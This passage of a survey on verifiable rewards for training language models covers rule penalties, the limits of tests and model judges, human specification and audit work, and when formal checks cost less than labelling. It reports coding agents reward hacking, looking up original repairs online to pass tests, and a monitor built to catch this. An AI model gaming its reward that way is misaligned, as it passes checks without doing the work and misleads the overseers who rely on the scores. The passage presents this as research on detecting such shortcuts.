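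On 39 tasks with patterns absent from training, the average share of rules obeyed rose from 62.8% to 80.3%, and the share of correct answers rose from 7.7% to 46.2%. The reward included correct answers, so the rules may not account for all of the improvement. The tasks used artificial arithmetic tools, and a program derived the rules from the reference solutions. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that in real use, experts would have to write the rules.

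*RLVP* (2026) keeps the two kinds of feedback apart during training. It applies the penalty for breaking a rule only to the tokens of the offending action, and it scales that penalty separately from the reward for the final result, so neither dominates the other.

### The limits of rewards for coding agents

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, argues that no fixed reward can keep working as coding agents improve. The team judges rewards by whether they are practical to run at the scale of training, reflect what the user wants and are hard to exploit. Tests are practical at that scale and fairly hard to exploit, but they check little of what the user wants. Language-model judges check more of it but are easier to exploit. Expert review reflects what the user wants and is hard to exploit, but it is too slow and expensive for training.

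The team's experiment with software repairs supports part of this argument. During training, some agents looked up the original repair online instead of working it out. A program monitored the agents' actions and penalised such shortcuts. After each period of training, a language model looked for new shortcuts for the program to penalise. The table averages three benchmarks.

| Result | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
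|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests without a detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer who looked only at the total would have chosen the worse agent. But the same monitor produced both the penalties and the final scores, so any shortcut it missed counted as honest work.

The Qwen team also used its engineers' reactions to a coding assistant as labels, so it didn't have to pay separately for human judgements. The engineers had used the assistant in their daily work, and a language model classified their reactions in about 536,000 rounds of conversation. Excluding opening requests, 20% of the reactions were negative and 3.5% were positive, since satisfied people usually move on to the next request. A model trained on these reactions solved 59.8% of the repairs on one benchmark, compared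 with 54.2% for a model trained only to imitate the conversations.

These results concern tests, judges and user reactions, so they apply only partly to formal proofs. The paper also cites Rice's theorem, which extends the undecidability of the halting problem to almost every question about what programs do. Proof checkers avoid this limit by requiring the model to supply the proof.

### Where the human work goes

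Yang and colleagues describe a gradual retreat of human supervision from individual answers to objectives, starting data, tools, environments, safety constraints and audits. When a checker takes over the labelling, four jobs remain:

- **Writing and reviewing specifications.** Someone must decide what the dose limit is and whether the formal rule expresses it. Models can draft the rules, but *interwhen* notes that inspecting the drafts takes expertise. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) has a model translate each rule back into English without seeing the original, which gives reviewers something easier to compare.
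- **Modelling the environment.** A rule about payments needs a reliable record of whom the customer has paid, just as the driving rules needed a description of the junction.
- **Choosing tasks.** The Qwen team found repair tasks that referred to private Slack discussions, and tests that required a particular spelling mistake. Such tasks were especially common among those the model never solved, so a low success rate doesn't always mean that a task is hard. The team used a language model to filter them, but first needed human labels to measure how well it did so.
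- **Auditing accepted outputs.** People have to read a sample of what the checker passes, and repeat the audit as training changes what the model writes.

This work needs more skill than choosing between two responses. A clinic can train many people to compare replies for tact, but it needs a pharmacist to approve the dose table.

### When checking is cheaper than labelling

Let K be the cost of writing and testing the specifications, including any model of the environment, and A the cost of audits. If the check replaces N human labels at a cost of h each, it is cheaper when

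K + A < N × h.

Computing usually adds little to the cost, since solvers can label thousands of steps in minutes, as they did for FoVer. Most of the cost is therefore fixed, so the cost per output falls as the developer reuses the check.

Pyatkin and colleagues used 54 kinds of constraint. If a programmer spent four hours on each check at $100 an hour, the checks would cost $21,600. A 50-hour audit of 300 accepted outputs at the same rate would add $5,000, for a total of $26,600. One pass through 60,000 prompts with 16 attempts each needs 960,000 verdicts. Using human labels for all of them would cost about $1.25 million, at the opening section's estimate of $1.30 per label.

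That comparison overstates the savings from formal checks, because developers train a reward model on a smaller set of human labels instead of buying one for every output. Ouyang's team collected rankings for 33,000 prompts, which would cost at least $43,000 at the same rate. The checks are still cheaper, but by a much smaller margin, and the reward model also covers qualities that no check can.

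A specification for a single program is harder to justify. In the project that Yan's team cited, each specification took about 4.4 hours. If an expert needs 15 minutes to review a program, the specification saves time only after about 18 attempts at the same task. A training run can easily exceed that, but someone who wants one small program may do better to read it. A specification is easier to justify when a mistake would be serious, because a reviewer can miss a rare case that a proof would cover.

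Labelling is cheaper when people can judge an output at a glance or when the requirements change often. If the clinic revises its preferred tone every month, staff can start ranking replies by the new standard the same day. The dose limit rarely changes and applies to every reply that mentions a drug, so a formal check for it can quickly save more than it costs to write.
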